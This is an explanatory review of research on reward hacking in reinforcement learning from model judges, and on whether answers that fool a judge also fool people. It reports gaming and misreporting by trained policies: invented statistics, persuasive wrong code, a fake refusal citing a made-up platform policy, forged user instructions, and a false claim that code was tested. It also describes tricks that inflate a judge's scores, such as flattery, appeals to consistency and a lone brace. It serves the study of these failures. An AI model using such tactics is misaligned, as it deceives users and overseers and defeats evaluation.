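# Testing whether training against model graders produces answers that fool people

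## The question and the quantities to measure

Reinforcement learning from a model judge trains a language model (the policy) by using another model's scores of its answers as the reward. The scoring model (the judge) can be a language model or a learned reward model. Developers use this method for tasks that no program can grade. It has a well-known weakness called reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better, or even while doing it worse. This can happen because a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

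Researchers know much less about how people respond to answers that fool a model grader. The policy may have learned to persuade readers in general, in which case human reviewers will miss the same errors. Or it may have learned to exploit a quirk of the one model that scored it, and a person will see at once that something is wrong. Distinguishing these cases takes an experiment, which depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

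### How a judge's score trains a policy

In each training step, the policy writes several answers, often eight, to every question in a batch, and the judge scores them all. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, and the next step starts from the updated policy. Liu and colleagues ran up to 1,200 of these steps. An accepted answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts one answer out of eight, that answer's advantage is about 2.6 times what it would be if the judge had accepted four.

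The score can take several forms. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a small, frozen model eight times whether the policy's final answer was correct and used the share of yes votes as the reward. Liu and colleagues had their judges grade from 0 to 9. Other developers give the judge a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria written for each question, and add up the weights of the criteria the judge marks as met.

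Correctness affects this training loop only through the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) state in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a policy learns a bad habit only if it produces the pattern at least occasionally and the judge rewards it. A flaw in the judge therefore does no harm if the policy never produces an answer that exploits it.

Training needs a judge when a script can't fully check the answer. A script can compare a sum with an answer key or run tests on a computer program. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) explains that open-ended questions in medicine or science have no such check, because a good answer must be accurate, complete, relevant and safe at the same time. Even programming is only partly checkable, since code can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled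 *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), which nobody can read fast enough to supply the reward. They expect developers to use each generation of models to grade the next, which would leave the judge weaker than the policy it grades.

### Three rewards that can disagree

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the judge is a reward model that developers fit to people's ratings.) The oracle reward, R*, measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward, R-human, is the verdict of an individual person with limited time. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that the policy receives. Wen and colleagues reason that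 R-train inherits human weaknesses because it is modelled on human verdicts, so a policy that exploits those weaknesses would raise both R-train and R-human without improving R*. They then tested this idea with human evaluators.

That reasoning is weaker for a general-purpose model prompted to grade. Its developers may have trained it partly on human ratings, but nobody fitted its scores to the judgments of the people who will read the answers. We therefore don't know how closely R-train and R-human move together.

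Suppose the question asks how many zeros are at the end of 100 factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 100. The policy answers 20, explaining that every zero needs a factor of 5 and a factor of 2, that there are plenty of twos, and that there are 20 multiples of 5 up to 100. The right answer is 24, because 25, 50, 75 and 100 each contain a second factor of 5, so R* is 0. The judge finds nothing wrong with the steps and accepts the answer, so R-train is 1. A reader with three minutes may well accept it too, in which case R-human is 1, but a reader who remembers the extra fives will reject it, making R-human 0.

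If the policy drops the explanation and writes only that the answer is 20 and that this is correct, R* is still 0. Some judges would still accept the answer. Lyu and colleagues list a bare claim of correctness among the outputs that model judges have graded as right. A person checking the answer would probably want to see some working. The policy earns the same reward with or without the explanation, so the training curve cannot show which version it is learning to write.

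### Counting approved errors

As an invented example, suppose people evaluate a policy's answers to the same 100 questions before and after training. The policy gets the same 50 wrong both times.

| | Before: approved | Before: rejected | After: approved | After: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (50) | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers (50) | 20 | 30 | 26 | 24 |

The approval rate, the share of all answers that people accept, rises from 60% to 66%. Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, stays at 50%. The evaluators' error rate, the share of answers that they wrongly reject or wrongly approve, rises from 30% to 36%. The false approval rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers (the bottom row) that people accept. It rises from 40% (20 of 50) before training to 52% (26 of 50) after it. A developer who measured only approval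 would see a gain of six points in a model that was no more accurate than before.

Approval can also rise because the answers have improved. If accuracy had gone up to 60% and people had judged answers as well as before, they would have approved 64 answers in 100, almost the same figure. The error rate has a different defect, because it depends on both how well the evaluators judge answers and how often the policy is correct. Suppose accuracy rises to 80%, and people still accept four correct answers in five but now accept 60% of the wrong ones. They make 28 mistakes in 100 verdicts, fewer than at the start, although they are much more likely to accept any given wrong answer. The false approval rate measures this change directly.

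It has a trap of its own, though. Training may teach the policy the easy questions, so that the wrong answers left over come from hard ones, where any reader would struggle to spot a mistake. The rate would then go up without any gain in persuasiveness. Wen and colleagues deal with this by computing it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. (Their printed formulas for the error rate and the false positive rate show R-train where the surrounding text clearly means R-human.)

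Published figures often have other denominators, so they need checking before they are compared. The "exploitation rate" of Lyu and colleagues is a share of all outputs, so the 26 approved errors in the table would count as 26% rather than 52%. Mahmoud and colleagues use the same name for the share of newly credited rubric criteria that a panel of stronger models unanimously rejects. Kenton and colleagues prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is calculated from all four cells. It is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 for guesswork, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. For the people in the table, it falls from 0.41 to 0.30. The coefficient is a good summary of how well an evaluator separates right from wrong, but it also changes when people start rejecting correct answers, which is a different failure from being misled into accepting wrong ones.

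### From the judge's errors to the reader's

The judge's false approval rate is calculated the same way. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 80% afterwards, while the human rate rises from 40% to 52%, as in the table. Transfer is the rise in the human false approval rate caused by training against the judge. The causal claim needs support, because almost any further training might make a model's prose smoother and its mistakes harder to see. The natural comparison is a ground-truth control, which is a policy trained in the same way but rewarded for actual correctness. If people's false approval rate for the control stays at 40%, transfer in this example is 12 percentage points.

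The transfer ratio is the rise in people's false approval rate divided by the rise in the judge's, which here is 12/60 = 0.2. It is not a standard measure, but it summarizes the comparison in one number. A ratio of 0 means that training raised the judge's false approval rate but not people's. A ratio of 1 means that both rose by the same amount. The ratio can also exceed 1, or be negative if the tricks that fool the judge make readers more suspicious.

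Reports should never give the ratio without the error rates behind it. A rise of 2 points for people and 10 for the judge also gives 0.2, but with such a small denominator, a few verdicts can change the result a lot. If the judge's rate hardly changes, the ratio is meaningless because the policy has not hacked the judge. The starting rates matter too, because a judge that starts at 20% can get worse by 80 points, while people who start at 40% can get worse by only 60. The ratio also doesn't show whether people and the judge are fooled by the same answers. In the example, the judge accepts 30 more wrong answers out of 50 and people accept 6 more. Those 6 might all fool the judge too, or the judge might reject some of them. Finding out requires comparing their verdicts on each answer.

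### Why the tests use questions with known answers

Calculating a false approval rate requires a count of wrong answers, so somebody has to know which answers are wrong. Developers who use judges usually lack this knowledge because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, if they had the correct answers they would simply train on them. Kenton and colleagues therefore use competition mathematics, where an answer key exists, and keep the key out of the reward, except in one comparison run that rewards correct answers directly. The key serves as hidden ground truth, a reliable record of which answers are correct that neither the judge nor the human evaluators see. In the ordinary judge-trained runs, checking answers against the key showed that the judge's scores kept rising after the policy's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall.

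Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model as a cheaper reference for tasks without an answer key. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models this way, but they call it a stronger reference, not ground truth. The difference matters for measuring whether people are fooled, because an error that deceives the judge, the panel and the human reader would be recorded as a correct answer that everyone rightly approved. The count would therefore miss the most persuasive errors. This is a practical worry, since Liu and colleagues found that some of their policies had learned to deceive the stronger model that served as their reference.

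Answer keys are also flawed, but less so. When Lyu and colleagues audited their automatic checker by hand, it agreed with the audit on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the checker marked wrong because of their format. If a person approves such an answer, it is counted as a false approval even though the person is right. If two of the 20 false approvals in the table's "before" columns were of this kind, the true rate would be 37.5% (18 of 48) instead of 40% (20 of 50). That 2.5-point difference is small compared with a rise of 12 points, but not compared with a rise of 3.

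The larger assumption is that results on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, building on a proposal by Ajeya Cotra known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts evaluate the results only at the end. The participants represent everyone who will one day depend on models that no expert can check. Bowman and colleagues allow existing answer keys to replace the experts, but concede that this narrows the conclusions.

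The analogy holds only to the extent that a policy learns the same kinds of persuasion on both sorts of task, and it may not always do so. Mathematics may understate the danger, because a reader can redo a calculation. An essay on a medical question can mislead by emphasis or omission even if every sentence is true, and a table with only the rows "correct" and "wrong" cannot record this. In one of the comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues, training against a rubric made answers more complete, but judges working without the rubric found them less factual, less concise and less relevant. Experiments could also overstate the danger, because participants usually work alone and under time pressure, whereas a patient with a real decision to make can ask a doctor.

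### Three views of what training does

One view is that a model that learns to fool model graders will also fool people. The graders learned what a convincing answer looks like from human writing and human ratings, so the confident tone and plausible evidence that earn high scores from them will also convince readers.

A rival view is that the exploits work only on the judge used in training, because training finds whatever most easily raises that model's score, and a phrase or format that inflates that score will strike a person as odd or worthless.

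Sceptics of the existing evidence suspect that models learn to fool people because of faulty training setups. If the policy or the judge lacks the material that separates right answers from wrong ones, training can reward only plausibility. In that case, the effect should shrink or vanish once both have the material.

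## The view that persuasion learned on a judge carries over to people

The argument for transfer is that judges learn from human writing and human ratings, so they come to favour what persuades people. If people tend to trust answers that sound confident, read smoothly and cite evidence, their ratings will favour those features even when the answer is wrong, and a judge trained on the ratings will too. A policy trained against this judge gets more reward for wrong answers with those features, so it writes more of them, and readers who trust the same features accept more wrong answers. This can happen without anyone intending it and without a human reading the policy's answers during training.

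The weakest part of the argument is the claim that training will find weaknesses that judges share with people, not just quirks of the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading people is harder than fooling the training reward, because the policy receives feedback only from the reward. Their example is an older summarization model trained on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The model scored well with summaries that people could barely read. Transfer is more plausible when the judge rejects crude tricks and a convincing argument becomes the easiest way left to get a wrong answer accepted.

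### The founding experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the argument on human evaluators, using two tasks with known answers. The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two of the four answer options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose an option and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests (small automatic checks) each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

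For the reading task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 531 example answers with arguments. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in two separate runs, each with its own reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts, given without a time limit, on answers and arguments of the same kind. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two models' answers.

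For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators with a script. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The script therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests, defined as the two that the most programs from the initial policy passed. The script's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, almost as strongly as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Correctness, defined by the complete set of tests, correlated with the evaluators' verdicts less strongly, at 0.49.

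The evaluators were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a trial phase. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

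### What happened to people's verdicts

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each dataset. The accuracy of the answers barely improved in any of the three runs, but people approved more answers and made more mistakes in judging them.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
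| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two unit tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers did worse than chance at choosing between the two options. They also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers accepted more wrong programs too, but mostly with 75% confidence, which may mean they knew how hard the problems were.

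If accuracy is flat, the increase in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers, is half the sum of the rises in approval and error. In programming this is about 14 points, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. In the task-specific reading run it is 10.8 points, but total approval rose by only 6, so approvals of correct answers must have fallen by nearly 5 points. Persuasive wrong answers account for most of the rise in error in that run, but the policy's arguments for correct answers also seem to have become less convincing.

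The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 250 questions, 200 were split about evenly between those both policies got right and those both got wrong, so each false approval rate is probably based on 100 wrong answers or fewer. With 100, the margin of error on a rise would be about 13 points either way. Rises of 18 to 24 points are hard to explain by chance, but they could easily be several points too high or too low.

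Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result. They compared each person's error rate on the two policies and found it was higher after training for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. Paired t-tests, which check whether the average change per person differs from zero, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result is the least secure because it comes from only ten people. These tests cover the overall error rate, so they don't separately establish that false approval rose.

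Laziness doesn't seem to explain the result either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies, but this is weaker evidence because they couldn't have spent longer on the trained policy's answers even if they had needed to.

### How the wrong answers persuaded

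Both reading policies invented evidence, but the trained policy did so more convincingly. On a question about what would happen if funds were redirected towards open-access journals, it defended the wrong option with invented statistics about economic benefits, presented as quotations. An evaluator cited these statistics as the reason for agreeing. The initial policy's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or even supported the other option.

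The trained policy also chose real quotations more skilfully. For a science-fiction story, it argued that a group of characters called the Belphins were aliens, when they were actually robots, and supported this with fragments that an evaluator could find in the passage. It also contradicted itself less than the initial policy, which sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, giving readers an easy reason to reject the answer. The trained policy's faulty reasoning about causes was also harder to spot.

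In programming, the changes defeated the methods people used to check the code. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code ran a few tests instead, and the wrong programs often passed all of them. In one pair of wrong programs, the initial policy's version passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, while the trained policy's version passed only 32.6%. The evaluator who saw the better program rejected it because its clear layout revealed a missing condition, while a different evaluator accepted the worse one after it passed three tests.

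Experienced programmers also look for code that will crash on unusual input. In a problem about giving change at a cinema, an evaluator noticed that the initial policy's program read a position outside a list. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it contained no such line and passed all five tests that another evaluator wrote.

These cases fit the argument for transfer well, particularly in programming, where the evaluators' tests played no part in training. Training to pass two easy tests had taught the policy to write programs that passed other easy tests too. But the cases are illustrations, and Wen and colleagues don't count how often each tactic changed a verdict. They did measure code structure, and found that the trained policy's wrong programs were less modular and more complex overall.

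### Comparison with a policy rewarded for correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained a ground-truth control for each task with the oracle reward, R*, which rewarded the reading policy only for choosing the correct option and the programming policy only for passing every test. People then evaluated answers to a random 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose slightly at most and in one case fell. The false approval rate rose much less than in the main runs.

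For programming, this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, because the program is both what the reward checks and what the evaluator reads. The evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

The reading comparison is harder to interpret because the oracle reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward the policy for arguing well. People often found its explanations unconvincing and answered that they were unsure, which counted as not approving. A policy can have a low false approval rate because it doesn't mislead people or because it argues badly, and this control cannot separate the two.

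### From fitted rewards to prompted judges

The experiment trained against two reward models fitted to human judgments and a script that ran two unit tests. None of these is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. Applying the result to today's prompted judges is an inference, because it assumes they happen to share people's weaknesses. Sceptics also dispute the experiment's training code, which bears on the view that faulty setups produce the effect.

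*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping advice, comes closer to the missing case. The researchers prompted Llama-3.1-70B to play a customer who needs a product with a certain feature. The customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and chose the more satisfactory service. Only the chatbots could see a table of product features. The researchers used 10,000 such choices to train a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy doesn't keep generating new answers for the judge to grade as it does in GRPO.

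They then tested the chatbot on people. Satisfaction averaged 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64%. Average utility was −0.16, on a scale where a purchase without the required feature counts as −1, no purchase as 0 and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. In one sample conversation, the chatbot told a customer that a television could play 3D films, although this wasn't specified in the table. The customer bought it because it was the cheapest.

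A second chatbot learned from a judge that also saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before choosing. People were about equally satisfied with it at first (3.69), but its utility was 0.43 and the regret rate was 23%. Liang and colleagues randomly assigned the 200 participants to the two chatbots, so the difference in outcomes comes from how the chatbots learned. The first chatbot, which learned from a model that hadn't seen the outcomes, gave advice that people also liked and later regretted.

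This supports transfer from a prompted judge, but the human study had no untrained chatbot for comparison, so it can't show how much the training raised people's errors. It also measured people's satisfaction with the conversation rather than whether they thought the answers were correct. The participants couldn't check the chatbot's claims against the table, so the same result would be expected if the real problem was that the judge lacked the material needed to recognize a false claim.

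Liang and colleagues separately tested whether their simulated customer behaved like real ones. In ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, the model's preferred store always matched the majority's choice, and its purchases matched the participants' 95% of the time. This is some evidence that a model can stand in for people, though ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The model and the people also lacked the same information, and they might agree less when a careful reader could catch the error.

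Prover–verifier games, which train one model to convince another, offer a further test of whether what convinces a model also convinces people.

### Weaknesses that judges and readers share

Prompted judges respond to persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write solutions with deliberate mistakes to questions from six mathematics benchmarks. Without changing the mathematics, they added sentences meant to influence the grader, using seven techniques that included flattery, pity, a claim that an expert had checked the solution and a claim that most people agreed with it. Fourteen language models graded the solutions from 0 to 5.

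All 14 judges gave some wrong solutions higher scores when the persuasive sentences were present. In detailed results for four of the judges, appeals to reciprocity, which mention the writer's effort and ask for fair treatment in return, raised the average score in 23 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Appeals to consistency, which suggest that the grader has approved similar work before, raised it in 22 and had the largest effect. The biggest increase from a single technique was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, in GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark. Combining two techniques raised another judge's scores by as much as 10.6%. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Telling a judge to ignore persuasion helped only with some techniques, and asking it to reason step by step tended to make it more susceptible.

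The effects were modest and uneven. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six benchmarks when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it, and lower scores on five when it claimed an expert's approval. Hwang and colleagues also had no human graders, so their results show a weakness in judges without showing that people share it. Some of the techniques would probably just puzzle a human reader. The consistency sentences refer to the grader's past assessments, and one identity sentence addresses the grader as a model designed to value logic. A policy could learn to influence the judge with such sentences without learning to persuade people.

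Ordinary explanations are better evidence that model judges and people share weaknesses, because people rely on explanations too. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. The image, question and answer stayed the same. The judges accepted an average of 57.6% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 70.3% with a plain justification and 70.1% with deliberately persuasive text. Explanations borrowed from other questions made the judges more likely to reject an answer, so the effect depended on the explanation supporting the particular answer. Such explanations are closer than flattery or pity to the tactics of Wen and colleagues' reading policy.

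The judges also accepted more of the correct answers when they came with an explanation. Their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones didn't clearly change, but they accepted both kinds more readily. A policy trained against such a judge would be rewarded for adding a plausible explanation to every answer, including the wrong ones.

Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though Luna was still swayed by plausible explanations on a separate set of questions. If later judges resist such explanations more consistently, training against them will be less likely to produce explanations that also mislead readers.

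Comparisons that include people give mixed results. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both human and model judges. This directly supports a shared weakness, and fake references resemble the invented evidence that Wen and colleagues observed. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), model persuaders succeeded with people in 83% of trials, compared with 65% for human persuaders. Human persuaders did significantly better when they argued for the truth. Models also did better with true claims, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The truth may therefore have protected people less when a model argued, but the result is too close to the usual threshold to settle this.

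Other comparisons show people and models responding differently to the same text. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of how wordy a response was had a correlation of 0.87 with its actual length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which model judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A policy could therefore gain reward by removing words like "probably" from its answers without becoming more convincing to people.

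Models may also be easier to persuade than people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), language models playing the audience for persuasive messages changed their views in response to trivial arguments, while an audience simulated with a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how beliefs depend on one another, resisted them. If real people behave more like the network, a policy could persuade a model judge with arguments too weak to persuade a human reader.

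### What training for persuasion does to people

Some experiments deliberately train models to persuade, which helps to show whether the skill extends beyond the training audience. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model trained to persuade Qwen3-14B succeeded in 52% of their conversations. It also succeeded in 75% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in training. The skill was evidently not specific to one model, but the new audiences were still language models.

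Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured the effect on people. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B altered to refuse fewer requests, and fine-tuned it on text from conspiracy websites, which removed its remaining resistance to writing persuasively. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimization to teach the model to favour arguments that had changed people's minds more than others had.

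The 835 participants each read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a US state. One group read texts the model wrote after the conspiracy stage, a second read texts it wrote after the persuasive fine-tuning, and a third read texts it wrote after preference optimization. A fourth group read texts from GPT-4, and a fifth read neutral texts. All the model-written texts were tailored to the participant's profile. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading, and the outcome was the average change in agreement.

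Agreement rose by 0.103 points after texts from the conspiracy-stage model and by 0.178 after texts from the model with persuasive fine-tuning, a fairly small difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization brought the rise to 0.185, but the further increase of 0.03 standard deviations was not statistically significant. GPT-4's texts and the neutral text each raised agreement by about 0.055. The gain from persuasive fine-tuning was largest among people who initially agreed least with the statements.

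These results show that training can make a small model's writing more persuasive to people. They are weaker evidence about whether persuasion learned on a judge carries over to people, because both stages of persuasion training used data from human participants, and a model judge only checked that candidate versions wrote coherent text. The results also measure changes in opinion rather than a false approval rate. Whether Puerto Rico should become a state has no established correct answer, so a reader whose opinion shifts has not necessarily accepted an error.

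The result for preference optimization counts somewhat against the transfer view, since it is the stage that most resembles training on a judge's scores. If preferences based on people's real changes of mind add so little, preferences from a model might add even less. But Dalmiere and colleagues built the preference pairs from arguments already used for fine-tuning, so there may have been little left to learn. With about 175 people in each of the two groups, the data are also compatible with a further gain of up to roughly 0.24 standard deviations. In addition, preference optimization learned from fixed pairs of arguments, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can try thousands of new ones and keep those the judge accepts.

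## The view that exploits stay with the judge

Because the reward comes only from the judge, training does not favour exploits that would also persuade people. The judge is a language model, and some of its weaknesses are unlike human ones. Several judges accept a single opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem, though a person would reject it at once. Writing a brace is much easier than writing a convincing false proof, so a policy that ever tries the brace should learn it first. Training would then put little pressure on the policy to learn anything more persuasive, because once the judge accepts all eight answers in a group, their advantages are zero and the question provides no further training signal.

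*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, a bias term and random noise. Reward hacking increases the bias term, so the danger to people depends on how much of that bias comes from weaknesses they share with the judge rather than from quirks of the judge, like the brace.

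Judges can also reward odd prose. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the German researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with their reasoning features switched on. "Nonsense" is Heilig's word, and other readers might judge the text less harshly, but training a policy against such a judge would do little to encourage prose that people enjoy.

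### A policy that learned to refuse

The most striking example comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested whether judges that reason before scoring are better to train against. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge and treated its scores as correct. They then used its scores for about 164,000 answers to train smaller judges, based on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

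The researchers used these judges to train three small policies on general requests for up to 1,200 steps. They then had gpt-oss-120b score each policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its original behaviour and giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b also failed to prevent it. The exploits worked on the training judge but not on gpt-oss-120b, as the view predicts.

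When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies were earning these scores with a trick, so the rising scores did not show that training had worked.

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change in order to become successful. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B replied that platform policy forbade it to write any text. It then printed a line marking the end of the response and added a note that the response had correctly refused the task. Below this, it made up a policy that banned essays, personal development plans and answers about habits. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real, reasoned that the answer contained no adversarial content, and gave it a score of 9.

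The same Llama policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. In creative writing it scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). On harder, mostly technical questions, where the baseline was o3-mini, it scored only 39.1%.

Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions. One of its tricks was to forge the user's instructions. Asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video, it wrote a script, then added a made-up version of the request that required exactly two headings and the word "done" at the end, and an answer that met these requirements. GPT-4.1 treated the made-up requirements as the user's own and marked down the competing answer for ignoring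 them.

### Whether people would reject these answers

Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs to identify the refusal strategy, but they didn't ask people to rate any, so the claim that people would reject them is an assumption. The study also couldn't have measured a false approval rate, because the requests had no answer key and the policies had fooled the model used in place of one.

For the refusals, the presumption is strong when the reader is the person who made the request, because they can see that there is no essay. It is weaker for a hired reviewer who doesn't know the platform's rules and sees a polite refusal that cites one of them. The screenshot answer is less clear. The forged instructions would look bizarre, but a hurried reader might stop after the script and believe the accompanying note, which said the script had been tested successfully on a Mac, even though the policy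 couldn't run code. A single output can therefore contain both a trick that fools only models and a false claim that fools people.

"Stays with the judge" is also too narrow a description, because the refusal trick worked on the small judge used in training, on gpt-oss-120b and apparently on GPT-4.1. At most, such exploits are limited to models, and perhaps only to related ones, since OpenAI made both of the larger judges.

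One comparison suggests why the trick spread. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that had never imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. On ordinary answers, the 4-billion-parameter version agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the original did (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet policies trained against it no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. An exploit may therefore carry over to another evaluator only when the training judge has learned that evaluator's way of reasoning as well as its verdicts. If people are like other evaluators in this respect, exploits learned on a judge that reasons unlike a person should rarely fool people. This extrapolates from models to people, but it is the best experimental support the view has.

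### Predicting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether an audit before training can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They used 14 patterns of empty or formulaic answer, including the lone brace, the word "True", random characters, the opener "Thought process:" and a claim that an advanced algorithm had confirmed the answer. They measured how often a judge accepted each pattern by submitting a fixed example of it as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. They also measured how often the starting policy produced each pattern unprompted, sampling it 4,000 times on each of two problem sets, one hard and one easy.

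A pattern's exposure is the expected number of times per training step that the judge will reward it, which is the product of the two rates and the 256 answers in a step. In one run, the policy wrote an empty claim of proof ("this can be proven by applying the following theorems") in 1.40% of its answers, and the judge accepted 90% of such claims. The exposure was 0.0140 × 0.90 × 256, or about 3.2. The policy imitated a system message slightly more often (1.87%), but the judge accepted only 30% of these answers, so the exposure was about 1.4. The policy should therefore exploit the empty claim first, and it did, beginning at step 60.

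The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers naturally, with only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matching any pattern. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in the examples used to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies. They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps with seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, all of them on hard problems. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, the policy also exploited the one with higher exposure first.

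The audit also showed that an accurate judge can be easy to exploit. A verifier fine-tuned to check answers judged the policy's ordinary answers correctly 98% of the time, compared with 93% for the model it was built from. But the verifier accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one.

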